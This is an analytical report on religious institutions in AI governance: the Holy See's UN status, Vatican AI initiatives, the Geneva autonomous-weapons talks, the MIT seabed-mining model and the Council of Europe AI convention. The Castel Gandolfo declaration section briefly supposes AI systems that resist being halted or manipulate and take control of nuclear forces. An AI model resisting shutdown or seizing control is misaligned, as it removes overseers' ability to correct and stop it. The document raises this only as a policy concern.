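The Holy See has been a permanent observer at the United Nations since 6 April 1964. According to its UN mission, it has chosen not to become a full member, mainly to stay neutral in particular political disputes. It cannot vote in the General Assembly, but it can often vote at the conferences where governments negotiate treaties. Most other religious institutions attend UN meetings as non-governmental organisations, as Quaker and Methodist groups did at the Law of the Sea talks.

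Many organisations consider this unfair. In 1999 an American group now called Catholics for Choice, which opposes Church teaching on contraception and abortion, began a campaign to take the status away. Its president, Frances Kissling, compared the Holy See's position to "Euro-Disney sitting on the Security Council", according to C-Fam's *Campaign to Kick the Vatican Out of the UN Grows*. By 2000 more than 525 organisations had endorsed the campaign, according to Catholics for Choice's *The “See Change” Campaign Makes Waves at Beijing +5*.

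Catholics for Choice (2013) argues on legal grounds that the Holy See is a government without a state, so treating it as a state is like calling the US Congress one. *The “See Change” Campaign* (Catholics for Choice, 2013) also objects on grounds of fairness that no other religion can speak and vote at UN conferences in this way.

Supporters reply that the Holy See has signed treaties and exchanged ambassadors for centuries, and that governments can deal with whomever they choose. C-Fam's *Frustrated Feminists, Catholic Dissidents Call for Demotion of Holy See at UN* reports that a declaration in the Holy See's favour gained more than 4,000 signatures, including those of large Protestant and Muslim groups. C-Fam, which was itself campaigning for the Holy See, relaunched the declaration in 2014 and eventually counted more than 6,800 groups. The governments that decide the matter also supported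 the Holy See in 2004, when the General Assembly confirmed its status and gave it additional rights, such as joining the Assembly's general debate.

The argument about fairness is the stronger of the two. International law has long recognised the Holy See's capacity to make treaties, but this does not explain why Catholics should have a vote at a conference when Muslims, Buddhists and Protestants do not. The Holy See's conduct at the Rome conference on the International Criminal Court also weakens its claim to neutrality, because it negotiated there for its own beliefs on gender and abortion. It had been a credible mediator over the Beagle Channel because it wanted nothing for itself. A government that disagreed with its beliefs might still trust it to mediate on data centres, but would have reason to ask which clauses the Holy See cared about.

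The Holy See was one of 122 delegations that voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017, and it ratified the treaty that September. The preamble recognises religious leaders among those who have worked to eliminate nuclear weapons. The treaty entered into force in January 2021, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations or has joined since, so it binds only countries without nuclear weapons of their own.

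## The Vatican and other faith bodies on AI

The Holy See can vote at many treaty conferences, but most of its work on AI has happened outside them. That work began in 2020 with a list of ethical principles for mainly companies and institutions to sign. By October 2026, Pope Leo XIV was asking governments to move towards banning a class of weapons, less than three weeks before their diplomats met to discuss it.

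| Date | Step | Who stood behind it | What it asked of governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | Rome Call for AI Ethics | A Vatican academy, Microsoft, IBM, a UN agency and an Italian ministry | To follow six voluntary principles |
| May 2026 | The encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* | The Pope | To regulate AI, for example with age limits for children |
| July 2026 | Rome declaration | More than 200 people at an assembly | A treaty on AI in nuclear command systems, and a coordinated slowdown |
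| September 2026 | AI4Peace symposium and association | Two Catholic institutions and the Italian office of the UN-mandated University for Peace | Nothing specific |
| October 2026 | Appeal before the weapons talks in Geneva | The Pope | "Concrete steps" towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons |

### From principles to an encyclical

The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that studies the ethics of medicine and technology, launched the Rome Call. Its six principles are transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Hardly anyone would object to these, which helped attract signatures. But a company could sign without changing any of its products, and the call has no inspectors or penalties.

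In 2024, Pope Francis told G7 leaders that no machine should ever decide to take a human life. In early 2025, two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a study that warned against lethal autonomous weapons. According to a commentary on the later encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, of the same title, the study provided the ethical basis, while the encyclical carries the full authority of Catholic social teaching.

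An encyclical is one of the highest forms of teaching in the Catholic Church. Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). That was exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical on industrial labour that began modern Catholic social teaching. Leo XIV addressed his encyclical to everyone, Catholic or not.

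Leo writes that no technology is neutral, because each reflects the people who "devise, finance, regulate and use it". He contrasts the Tower of Babel, which people built out of pride, with the rebuilding of Jerusalem, a slower project that the whole community shared. He warns against an "idolatry of profit that sacrifices the weak". These passages explain why the public should have a say in how AI develops, but they contain no limits or definitions that a treaty drafter could use.

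Stanciuc (2026), in *The Vatican is turning its AI campaign into permanent machinery this week*, thinks parts of the encyclical resemble a set of regulations more than a work of theology. Leo wants lawmakers to set age limits for children and hold platforms accountable, and he argues that data should not belong entirely to private companies. National parliaments could act on all of this without an international agreement.

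Arms control specialists have related the encyclical to their own field. In the Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (2026), Maryann Cusimano Love of the Catholic University of America presents it as a call for disarming AI at a time when, in her view, the US government has largely given up on safeguards. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) describes it as calling for a global effort to regulate AI, which could mean either a treaty or national laws and common standards.

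Leo used "disarm" in a broader sense than arms control, although the word encourages that reading. When he presented the encyclical on 25 May, he said he had chosen the word deliberately and compared AI with nuclear energy. He explained that he wanted AI to be "freed from logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death", which covers a company that exploits its users as well as an army that automates its targeting. He did not connect the word with a particular negotiation until October.

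On 30 October Leo told AI researchers and other experts at the Vatican that the "most urgent" challenge was to identify international institutions that would put ethical principles into practice, according to the Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026). He wanted these institutions to have shared standards, independent oversight and clear ways of holding people accountable, so that others could challenge decisions about AI and obtain remedies for harm. His emphasis on this task strongly suggests that he did not think the encyclical had settled who should do it.

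### The assembly at Castel Gandolfo

In July the Vatican hosted a meeting that came closer to treaty language, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War. It brought more than 200 people to the papal estate at Castel Gandolfo, outside Rome, including Nobel laureates, nuclear weapons researchers, leaders of several faiths and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The organisers had also announced representatives from Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to ICN's *World experts to discuss peace and AI at Castel Gandolfo*. They promised a dialogue in the style of a conclave, the closed meeting where cardinals elect a pope.

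The Vatican hosted the assembly but did not organise it alone. The promoters included Pugwash, whose scientists had proposed the "black boxes" for the nuclear test ban, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. CADE's *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI* (2026) reports that the final session, on 16 July, took place in Rome's City Hall instead of on Vatican property.

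The participants adopted a declaration there, published as the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). It includes several requests that governments could turn into law:

- An international treaty should prohibit the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems.
- Governments should not permit fully automated self-improvement of AI systems unless someone has the means to monitor and halt them.
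- Governments, companies and international organisations should make a "coordinated slowdown" of frontier AI possible through verification and testing.
- Nuclear-armed states should check how easily AI could manipulate their forces or take control of them.

A drafter would have trouble with the word "reckless". It implies that some uses of AI in nuclear command, such as sorting satellite images, are acceptable, but the declaration does not specify how to tell which ones. Each nuclear power could sign and then describe its own systems as careful. The clause on self-improvement is more useful because it includes a condition that inspectors could try to test. They would still need a way to show that a halt would work on a system that resisted it.

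The signers were individuals, more than 200 of them according to Catholic World Report's *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration on limits for AI* (2026). The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) names two, the former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos and the Congolese doctor Denis Mukwege. The published text has no list of signatures, so readers cannot tell how many employees of the AI companies signed. Cardinal Baldassare Reina, the vicar general of Rome, attended the ceremony. But the text is, by its own description, the work of the assembly's participants, so it does not commit the Holy See or any government.

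The declaration also supports the UN's scientific panel on AI. Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the panel, spoke at the event. As a Nobel laureate she was a natural choice of speaker, but her involvement means the support did not come entirely from outside the panel.

The declaration's influence is hard to find in any official text. The Chinese summary of the Shenzhen summit in November recorded that AI should stay under human control, as the signers had asked. But in 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi had already affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, so neither government needed the laureates to suggest the idea. The declaration's new demand was for a binding treaty, which the United States and China have not taken up.

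Clarke quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a security policy group, as calling the declaration a useful starting point whose value depends on what governments do next. The assembly could at least bring nuclear specialists and AI developers together. Brian Schmidt, a Nobel laureate in physics, thought this had clarified the risk.

### AI4Peace and the appeal to Geneva

The next event, a symposium called AI4Peace, opened on 21 September at the Pontifical Lateran University in Rome. The Italian office of the University for Peace organised it with the Lateran and the Pontifical Academy for Life, and they plan to repeat it every two years. According to Stanciuc, the organisers intended to close it the next day by founding the AI4Peace International Association. The speakers included the economist Jeffrey Sachs and the legal scholar Antoinette Rouvroy.

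In a short message read out by a priest, Leo wrote that AI should serve the dignity of every person and strengthen the bonds of the human family. The symposium's opening included no draft clause and no request to a particular government. A permanent association could follow a negotiation for years, as the seismologists did with the test ban, but it would first need a task and people with the expertise to carry it out.

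Leo's address of 30 October was much more specific than the encyclical, and unlike the encyclical it had a specific audience and a deadline. *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) quotes him as encouraging the states due to meet in Geneva "to take concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons". He was joining a campaign that others had started. In August the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had urged the same conference to begin negotiating binding rules.

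### What the Geneva conference decided

The conference reviewed the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols for different weapons. The Holy See has been a party since 1997, so it had the standing of a negotiating party and did not have to rely on the Pope's public appeal.

Most governments wanted to start negotiating a new protocol. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the effort, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covered autonomous weapons. Because the conference decides by consensus, either could block negotiations.

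*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed over the final days. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the important words were in square brackets, which diplomats use for wording they have not agreed on. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed sure how to define, and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they had been removed by half past three.

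The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The same group of governmental experts that has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 will work on it in 2027 and 2028, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Governments will decide only afterwards whether the result should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a significant step forward. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate.

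Leo had asked for steps towards a ban, but the final wording does not mention prohibitions. Neither JURIST nor Løvold credits any of the language to the Holy See. Its delegation could also have used the consensus rule to block the weak text, but that would have left no mandate at all, so a veto is little use to a party that wants stronger rules.

The appeal may still have some effect on the talks over the next two years. For example, Catholic voters in countries that favour a treaty might press their governments to keep negotiating, or to negotiate outside the convention, as supporters of the treaty banning nuclear weapons did. A treaty made elsewhere would avoid the Russian and American vetoes, but probably neither country would join it.

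### Could the Vatican mediate between Washington and Beijing?

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI hopes the Vatican will help lead a treaty process. The most detailed case for Vatican mediation is *Could the Vatican mediate US-China AI peace?*, an essay on Joanna Wiaterek's website. It appears to date from 2025, before the US and China resumed official talks. Wiaterek describes three possibilities.

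One proposal is a single study week at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, where American and Chinese scientists would write a joint report on the risks of AI. Another is a regular forum, perhaps every six months, for exchanging forecasts and safety concerns. In the third, the Pope would invite officials from both governments to negotiate a binding agreement. Wiaterek accepts that the third would look idealistic without one of the others to prepare for it.

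The academy did similar work in the 1980s, when it gave scientists from both sides of the Cold War a neutral place to discuss nuclear weapons. Its members now include Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. His membership would help attract other scientists, although as a company head he also has something to gain or lose from the limits they discuss.

The Vatican has good access to Washington. Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic convert, told The New York Times that the American government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership" on AI but that the Church was. He was inviting the Church to give moral guidance, but in the same interview he worried that China would not pause if the United States did, which is a verification problem that moral guidance cannot solve.

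The Holy See has much weaker access to Beijing. It has no diplomatic relations with the People's Republic and recognises the government in Taiwan instead, which Beijing regards as a challenge to its sovereignty. The two sides do have a working channel through their 2018 agreement on the appointment of Catholic bishops in China, which they extended in 2024 for four years. The agreement shows that they can negotiate on a sensitive subject and keep the terms confidential, but the officials who handle religious affairs have little to do with frontier AI.

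Wiaterek cites the Beagle Channel settlement and the 2014 thaw between the United States and Cuba as precedents for high-level mediation. Pope Francis wrote to both presidents that year, and the Vatican received their delegations. But in each case the Holy See had diplomatic relations with both countries, and it has none with China.

The Vatican's neutrality is harder to judge. The Holy See has no stake in the AI race, but Pope Leo XIV, who was born in Chicago, is the first pope from the United States. Chinese officials might suspect him of sympathy for his own country, whatever he does.

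His quarrel with President Trump partly answers that suspicion. On 28 September, on the flight home from France, Leo said that worries about AI going rogue were not "fake news" (ABC News, *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'*, 2026). He was not "in panic mode", but thought people could not just sit back (Dulle, *Pope Leo is not 'in panic mode' about an A.I. catastrophe*, 2026). Beijing can see from the quarrel that he does not speak for the White House, but a president who dislikes being contradicted in public also has less reason to trust him with a private message.

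Leo has also taken sides on questions that the two governments would have to negotiate. He wants a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which the United States resisted in Geneva. If he mediated on AI, he would have his own preferences about the terms, unlike the mediator in the Beagle Channel dispute.

A mediator also needs an invitation, and neither the United States nor China is known to have issued one. In a message to the AI for Good summit, a UN conference, Leo affirmed that the Holy See was open to dialogue on AI, according to Catholic Culture's *Holy See is open to dialogue on AI, papal message emphasizes*, but this falls well short of offering to mediate. The two countries can already talk directly, but they have not agreed on what to limit or how to check compliance.

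A regular scientific forum is therefore the most promising of the three ideas. It would not require diplomatic relations or need either president to accept the Pope as a go-between. But it would partly duplicate the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which already bring Chinese and Western scientists together. The Vatican could host those scientists as a state separate from both countries, which might matter if visas or political pressure made it difficult to meet in China or the United States.

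### Other faiths

Other religious institutions have mostly worked through joint statements. Muslim and Jewish leaders, including representatives of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and the Chief Rabbinate of Israel, signed the Rome Call in January 2023. Leaders of other religions, including Buddhism and Hinduism, signed it in Hiroshima in July 2024. The location linked AI to nuclear weapons two years before the assembly at Castel Gandolfo. Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist movement that began in Japan, helped promote that assembly.

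Protestants have written their own texts on AI, and not all of these agree with the Pope about autonomous weapons. The public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published an evangelical statement of principles on AI in 2019. The statement accepts that AI could reduce deaths in war and protect civilians. It calls for human oversight or review of any lethal action that depends on AI, but not for a ban.

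The World Council of Churches, which brings together Protestant and Orthodox churches, expressed concern about unregulated AI in 2023. In May 2025, two American evangelical pastors, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to Trump and pointed him to Pope Leo's warnings. They supported the rapid development of useful tools but opposed autonomous, smarter-than-human machines that nobody knew how to control. Their position was close to that of campaigners who want to limit superintelligence, and Trump had reason to listen to the two pastors.

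None of these groups has the Holy See's right to sign treaties. The G20 Interfaith Forum, which has met alongside the G20 since 2014, can send recommendations to governments, but it has no part in drafting what the leaders sign. Trump's AI task force has promised to reach out to religious organisations but has not given them a formal role.

### Who chose them, and whose morals are these?

A nonreligious person could reasonably ask why a bishop should have any say in an AI treaty. Cardinals elect the Pope, and the public cannot remove him. The world's 1.4 billion Catholics did not vote for his views on AI and do not all share them. Vance is Catholic and serves in the government that opposed binding rules in Geneva.

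Leo's supporters can answer that nobody elected the heads of the AI companies either. Love reads the encyclical mainly as a complaint that a few technology leaders are making decisions that belong to everyone. This is a good reason to widen the discussion, but parliaments and citizens have a better claim than religious leaders to make those decisions.

Another argument for involving religious institutions is that a treaty requires moral judgements whoever writes it. Seismologists could not calculate how much risk of a secret nuclear test was acceptable, and computer scientists cannot calculate this for a secret training run. Religious institutions have long debated such questions. But a claim based on revelation persuades only people who already accept that revelation, whereas other people can check a scientist's calculation.

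The philosopher John Rawls suggested that citizens may bring religious arguments into politics as long as they also offer reasons that people of other beliefs could accept. Pope Leo's appeal to keep humans in control of weapons easily meets this condition. The Red Cross and dozens of governments want much the same thing, and they base their case on the protection of civilians and the laws of war.

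His view of the machines is more contentious. "Machines are tools, not persons," he said on 30 October, and he rejected proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personhood. He gave a secular reason, that personhood would let the humans responsible for harm hide behind a faceless entity. A drafter could use that reason to keep companies liable. But some philosophers think future systems might have experiences that matter morally, and a treaty that permanently ruled this out would take a position on an open question.

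The objection is also stronger in China than in the United States, the two countries that would have to lead. Many American voters belong to a church, and some senators would take a bishop's support for a treaty seriously. Most people in China identify with no religion, and the Communist Party is officially atheist. A prominent role for the Vatican could make an agreement easier to defend in the US Senate but harder in Beijing.

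## Church groups and a computer model at the Law of the Sea talks

In the late 1970s, Quaker and Methodist groups helped negotiate the Law of the Sea treaty without asking anyone to share their beliefs. Governments were arguing about what mining companies should pay for minerals from the deep seabed, and no delegation knew what a company could afford. The church groups introduced delegates to researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had built a computer model of a seabed mine. The delegates agreed on the payments, but the United States then rejected the treaty.

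### A fee nobody could calculate

The minerals were in manganese nodules, lumps of ore an inch or two across that lie on the ocean floor and contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, warned that technologically advanced countries might take the seabed for themselves, and proposed treating it as the common heritage of mankind. The Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, held from 1973 to 1982, had to turn that idea into rules.

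From 1976 the delegates worked on a compromise called the parallel system. Companies would mine some sites, paying a new International Seabed Authority for the right, and the Authority would mine others through its own business, the Enterprise. According to LitCharts' *Law of the Sea Conference*, a study guide to the negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes*, India worried that developing countries would fall further behind and demanded a fee, which the United States refused. *Getting to Yes* puts the demand at $60 million for each site, payable years before a mine earned anything.

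Nobody had run a commercial seabed mine, so nobody could say whether $60 million was reasonable. Popular estimates that the nodules were worth hundreds of billions of dollars made almost any fee look small. The mining companies had their own cost estimates but had a motive to make mining look expensive.

### The model of a mine

J. D. Nyhart, a professor of management and ocean engineering, led the MIT team. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US government's ocean agency, commissioned the work, which the team published as *A cost model of deep ocean mining and associated regulatory issues* (Nyhart, 1978). A shorter account for businesses, *Deep Ocean Mineral Mining* (Doelling, 1978), explains how the model worked.

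The user entered almost 200 values, including the water depth, the distance to port, the metal content of the nodules and the tax rules. The model then calculated what equipment the mine would need. Deeper water, for example, required more pumping power and different pipes, which raised the cost. The standard case was a mine 18,000 feet down and 1,750 nautical miles from port that brought up three million tons of nodules a year.

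Such a mine would cost about $560 million before it sold anything, including $50 million for research and $16 million for finding a site. Running it would cost about $100 million a year. Each year it would sell $171 million of nickel, $53 million of copper and $35 million of cobalt, or $258 million in all. The standard case assumed no income from manganese.

From these figures the model calculated the company's rate of return. A company values future money less than money today, so it discounts each year's cash flow. If CF is the cash flow in year t and r is the discount rate, the project's net present value is the sum of

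CF / (1 + r)^t

over all the years of the project. The rate of return is the value of r that makes this sum zero. In the standard case it was 18.14%, so a company that needed 15% a year would invest and one that needed 20% would not.

### What a fee does to the return

Doelling does not test any of the fees that governments proposed, but the published results allow a rough calculation. The mine had a net present value of $144.6 million at a discount rate of 12%, and $36.4 million at 16%. If the company paid the $60 million fee that India proposed on the first day of the project and got no tax relief on it, these values would fall to $84.6 million and minus $23.6 million. The net present value would then reach zero at a discount rate of about 15%, so the fee would lower the company's rate of return by roughly three percentage points.

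Other charges can be compared in the same way, because a fixed annual payment has the same effect as higher running costs, and a percentage of sales has the same effect as lower revenue. Nyhart's team had tested 25% changes in both running costs and revenue. The figure for a 5% charge is an estimate based on those tests.

| Charge on the company | Rate of return |
|---|---|
| None | 18.1% |
| 5% of sales, about $13 million a year | About 16.5% |
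| $25 million a year during production | 15.1% |
| $60 million on the first day | About 15% |
| 25% of sales, about $65 million a year | 9.5% |

The $25 million annual charge and the $60 million fee leave the company with nearly the same return. But over 20 years of production, the annual charge would bring the Authority $500 million, more than eight times as much as the fee. Developing countries could therefore collect far more money without deterring more companies if they were willing to wait for it, an option delegates would have missed if they argued only about whether the fee should be high or low.

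The tests also showed that a two-year delay between investing the money and starting work would cut a company's return to 12.95%, lower than its return if it paid $25 million a year. A company that expected legal disputes over its site might therefore reasonably pay a fee for a secure right to mine under a treaty.

Metal prices mattered even more than delays. A 25% fall in the price of nickel lowered the return by 5.36 percentage points, to about 12.8%. A fixed fee that a company could afford in a good year might ruin it in a bad one, which was a reason to take part of the payment as a share of profits.

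### Away from the conference

Three American organisations with Quaker and Methodist roots, known as the Neptune Group, arranged for Nyhart's team and the delegates to meet outside the formal sessions. According to the Pulitzer Center, a Quaker couple, Sam and Miriam Levering, had made the treaty their cause. The group could invite delegates to meetings where they did not have to defend their governments' positions. Unlike the Holy See at many treaty conferences, it could not vote or propose wording.

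At such a meeting, delegates could ask what would happen under a proposal without putting the question on the record. *Getting to Yes* tells how India's representative learned that a $60 million fee would make mining practically impossible, and agreed to reconsider. The Americans, who had got most of their information from mining companies, learned that a company could afford some initial fee, and they changed their position too. The story is probably a little too neat, because on the 1978 figures the fee would have made the mine much less attractive but not impossible, unless India also wanted other large payments.

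Tommy Koh of Singapore chaired the negotiating group on finance and later became president of the conference. He used the model to test possible compromises, because with it he could compare very different proposals by the same measure, the company's return. The results also gave delegates a respectable reason to change their minds. James Sebenius, who had first-hand experience of the talks, explains in *The computer as mediator* (1982) that a model can lead opponents to leave entrenched positions without appearing to concede to each other.

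The participants thought the model important enough to discuss after the talks. In 1983 Koh, Nyhart and Sebenius held a panel on it at the New York Academy of Sciences with Elliot Richardson, who had led the American delegation. *The Elements of Negotiation Management* (Nyhart and Samarasan, 1987) says the model "helped to bring consensus". Nyhart was judging his own work, but Sebenius also treats the seabed talks as a case where a model helped.

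### Which terms came from the model

The 1982 convention sets out the payments in Article 13 of its third annex. A company would pay $500,000 to apply and then $1 million a year until production began, far less than India had wanted in advance. After that it could choose between two systems:

- It could pay a charge on the value of its metals, 5% for the first ten years of production and 12% afterwards.
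- It could pay a lower charge of 2%, rising to 4%, together with a share of its net proceeds from mining. The share started at 35% and could reach 70%, depending on the company's return and on whether it had recovered its development costs.

The second option, called the mixed system, most resembles the model's results. It takes little money early, when a payment does the most damage, and much more once the mine is profitable. The charge also drops from 4% back to 2% in any year when the higher rate would push the company's return below 15%. Negotiators could hardly have chosen such thresholds sensibly without a way to estimate returns. In August 1979 Sebenius and Lance Antrim, one of the model's builders, analysed a Norwegian proposal on the financial terms, and the American delegation produced its own analysis of a mixed system the same month.

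Another clause may be based on the cost breakdown. The Authority was to share only in the profits from mining, not from refining the metals on land, so the convention had to divide a company's profits between the two. For a company producing nickel, copper and cobalt, the convention counts at least 25% of the net proceeds as coming from mining. Doelling reports that about a quarter of the investment was a direct result of working at sea, and that most of the rest went into refining. The similar shares suggest a link, though negotiators might have chosen a round number like 25% anyway.

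The model probably contributed mainly to the structure of the payments, while governments bargained over the percentages. Delegates could use it to estimate what a 5% charge would do to a company, but not to decide how much of the profit humanity deserved, so the rates themselves cannot have come from it. Sebenius's later book, *Negotiating the Law of the Sea*, treats the financial terms as the outcome of bargaining, which also covered how to finance the Enterprise.

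### Why delegates trusted it

Delegates from developing countries had good reason to be suspicious of the model. It came from an American university, an American agency had paid for it, and the United States had a strong interest in low fees. Mining companies, banks, other technical schools and two US government agencies had commented on earlier drafts, but Doelling names no reviewer from a developing country.

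Delegates had several reasons to trust the model. Nyhart's team did not speak for the American delegation, whereas the scientists at the 1958 test ban talks had belonged to government teams. The team had developed more than three quarters of its cost estimates independently of the four main mining consortia. Delegates could also test the model in a way they could not test an expert's unexplained opinion. Its assumptions were public, so a delegate who doubted the price of nickel could ask for a different price and see what changed.

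The results also did not fully support either side. If the model had shown that companies could not afford any fee, delegates might well have dismissed it as American propaganda.

Nyhart and Samarasan argue that negotiators gain most when they build a model together, because this exposes unrealistic private assumptions and draws attention away from fixed positions. They present this as a hypothesis, not a research finding. The seabed delegates did not build the MIT model, but they could at least learn what was in it by questioning its authors.

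The church groups made that questioning easier. They had no shares in a mining company and no seabed claim, so an invitation from them did not look like lobbying by the industry or the State Department. They could also keep working on the subject for years, while governments replaced their delegates. As hosts, they did not need to know about metal prices, because the researchers did.

They did support the treaty, however. In 1980 the United Methodist Church passed a resolution, still in its *Book of Resolutions* (2024), that supported an international agency to manage seabed resources and urged governments to ratify the treaty. The Neptune Group also promoted the treaty in Washington and in the press, according to *Citizen Action For Global Change* (Levering and Levering, 1999), a favourable history by members of the campaigning family. This support did not undermine the meetings on finance,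 probably because the groups wanted an agreement but had no preferred fee. A delegate who opposed any international seabed agency would have had less reason to trust them.

An AI treaty could use a similar model to show how much a limit on computing power would reduce companies' sales, or how much a delay would affect their investment. AI companies hold most of the cost figures, as the mining consortia did. American and Chinese officials would find it easier to accept a model that let them substitute their own assumptions than a forecast from either country's laboratories.

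### Where the model did not help

Ronald Reagan became US president in 1981 and ordered a review of the draft convention. His administration objected to requirements that companies sell their technology to the Enterprise and to developing countries, and to limits on how much metal companies could produce. It mainly opposed giving an international body such powers over private business, so a better estimate of a company's return could not have resolved its objections.

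Koh (1983), in *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea*, accepted that the production limits might be "ideologically obnoxious" to believers in free markets. But he argued that they would have no practical effect, since experts, including American ones, expected too few mines to reach them. He also pointed out that companies that had already invested could get exclusive rights to explore their sites. Neither argument changed the American position. On 30 April 1982 the United States asked for a vote, the conference's first on a matter of substance, and was one of four countries to vote against the convention.

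In an article published the same year, Sebenius warned that the kind of reasoning a model offers may be irrelevant where negotiators' basic values or ideologies clash. The church groups could not resolve such a clash either. They had helped delegates who wanted a deal to find one, but the new administration was not sure it wanted this deal.

Later work also cast doubt on the model's cost estimates. *An Economic Analysis Of A Pioneer Deep Ocean Mining Venture* (1982), a separate study supported by NOAA's Sea Grant programme, put the investment for a mine of the same size at almost $1.5 billion in 1980 dollars, more than two and a half times the MIT figure. Inflation explains only part of the difference. In Nyhart's tests, a 25% rise in capital investment had cut the return to 15%. The model used a single value for each input, so users could test a higher cost but not learn how likely it was.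 Delegates had written detailed rates into the treaty without reliable estimates of what mining would cost.

Several countries with mining companies stayed out of the convention and relied on national laws. Broadus and Hoagland (1984) found that the mining consortia were by then doing little beyond securing legal advantages and access to the best sites.

In 1994 governments rewrote the seabed terms in a separate agreement so that industrial countries would join. They replaced the compulsory technology sales and the detailed payment rates with general principles, which the International Seabed Authority's *DSM* (2017) lists. For instance, the payment system should be fair and simple, and its rates should be similar to those for mining on land, so that seabed miners would not get an artificial advantage. Governments also dropped the annual fee of $1 million and left the Authority to set a new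 amount. The United States has still not ratified the convention.

The 1994 agreement left the Authority to work out the actual rates. It turned to MIT again, this time hiring the university's Materials Systems Laboratory itself, and the laboratory compared several payment systems in *Development of an Economic Model* (MIT, 2022). In 2019 MIT also compared four economic models of seabed mining and presented the results to a working group, according to a brief by the International Seabed Authority (2022), so negotiators no longer have to rely on a single set of assumptions. As of February 2026 the Authority had not approved any commercial mining contracts, according to Greenpeace (2026), so no company has yet paid it a royalty under either set of terms.

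## The Council of Europe convention on AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The treaty requires governments to apply their existing commitments on human rights, democracy and the rule of law to AI, but gives them a lot of freedom in how they do so. Charities, academics and companies had official places at the governments' negotiations, but could not attend the meetings where delegates worked out the wording. At the seabed talks, church groups did their most useful work outside the formal sessions.

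Negotiators argued most about two limits on the convention's reach. One lets a state exempt its national security activities, and the other lets it choose how to deal with private companies.

### Who took part

An advisory committee did the preparatory work from 2019 to 2021, with civil society groups, academics and companies in its working groups. In 2022 a new Committee on AI took over and negotiated the treaty. The convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) lists 11 non-member states that took part in the negotiations: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Israel, Japan, Australia and the Holy See. The European Commission negotiated for the EU. Sixty-eight people from civil society, universities and industry attended as observers.

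The committee gave the writing to a smaller drafting group, open only to governments and organisations that could later become parties.

| Participants | Vote in the committee | Access to the drafting group | Right to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 member states | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | Through its 27 members | Yes | Yes |
| 11 non-member states | No | Yes | Yes |
| 68 observers from outside government | No | No | No |

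*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) drew on interviews with seven people, most of whom had taken part in the negotiations. It found that the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks. The United States had no vote, but other governments badly wanted its signature.

The Holy See could join the drafting group, which no charity could, but its contribution is almost undocumented. The explanatory report does not attribute any wording to the Holy See, and Hoxtell's account of the delegations' positions does not mention it. Article 7, on human dignity, would suit Catholic teaching, but Hoxtell traces the emphasis on dignity to the EU, which wanted the treaty to match its AI Act.

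### The closed drafting group

The United States asked for closed drafting and got it, according to Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023). Participating countries did not want their positions made public, especially as the United States had been trying from the start to narrow the treaty. Officials gave Hoxtell two other reasons: a group of states would work faster, and closed sessions would let delegates speak more frankly after a series of leaks. The Commission at first preferred to include civil society, but relented when some EU governments sided with the United States and Britain.

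Accounts differ on whether the committee properly decided this. Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence* quotes an earlier Euractiv report that the committee made no formal decision, and that the Council's staff, under American pressure, recorded the proposal in the minutes as if it had been agreed. That claim rests on anonymous sources. The official record, the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023), dates the decision to September 2022 and describes how the committee returned to it in January 2023.

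By then six observer groups, including AlgorithmWatch and the Istanbul Bar Association, had written to the committee's chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, asking to join the drafting group or at least to watch it without speaking. Four member states supported closer observation. Schneider answered that civil society had already contributed a great deal to the advisory committee, and promised that the full committee would meet before and after every drafting session so that observers could comment on each new text. The committee upheld the decision to keep observers out of the drafting group. Whatever happened in September, the United States was not solely responsible, because the governments with votes could have opened the group in January and chose not to.

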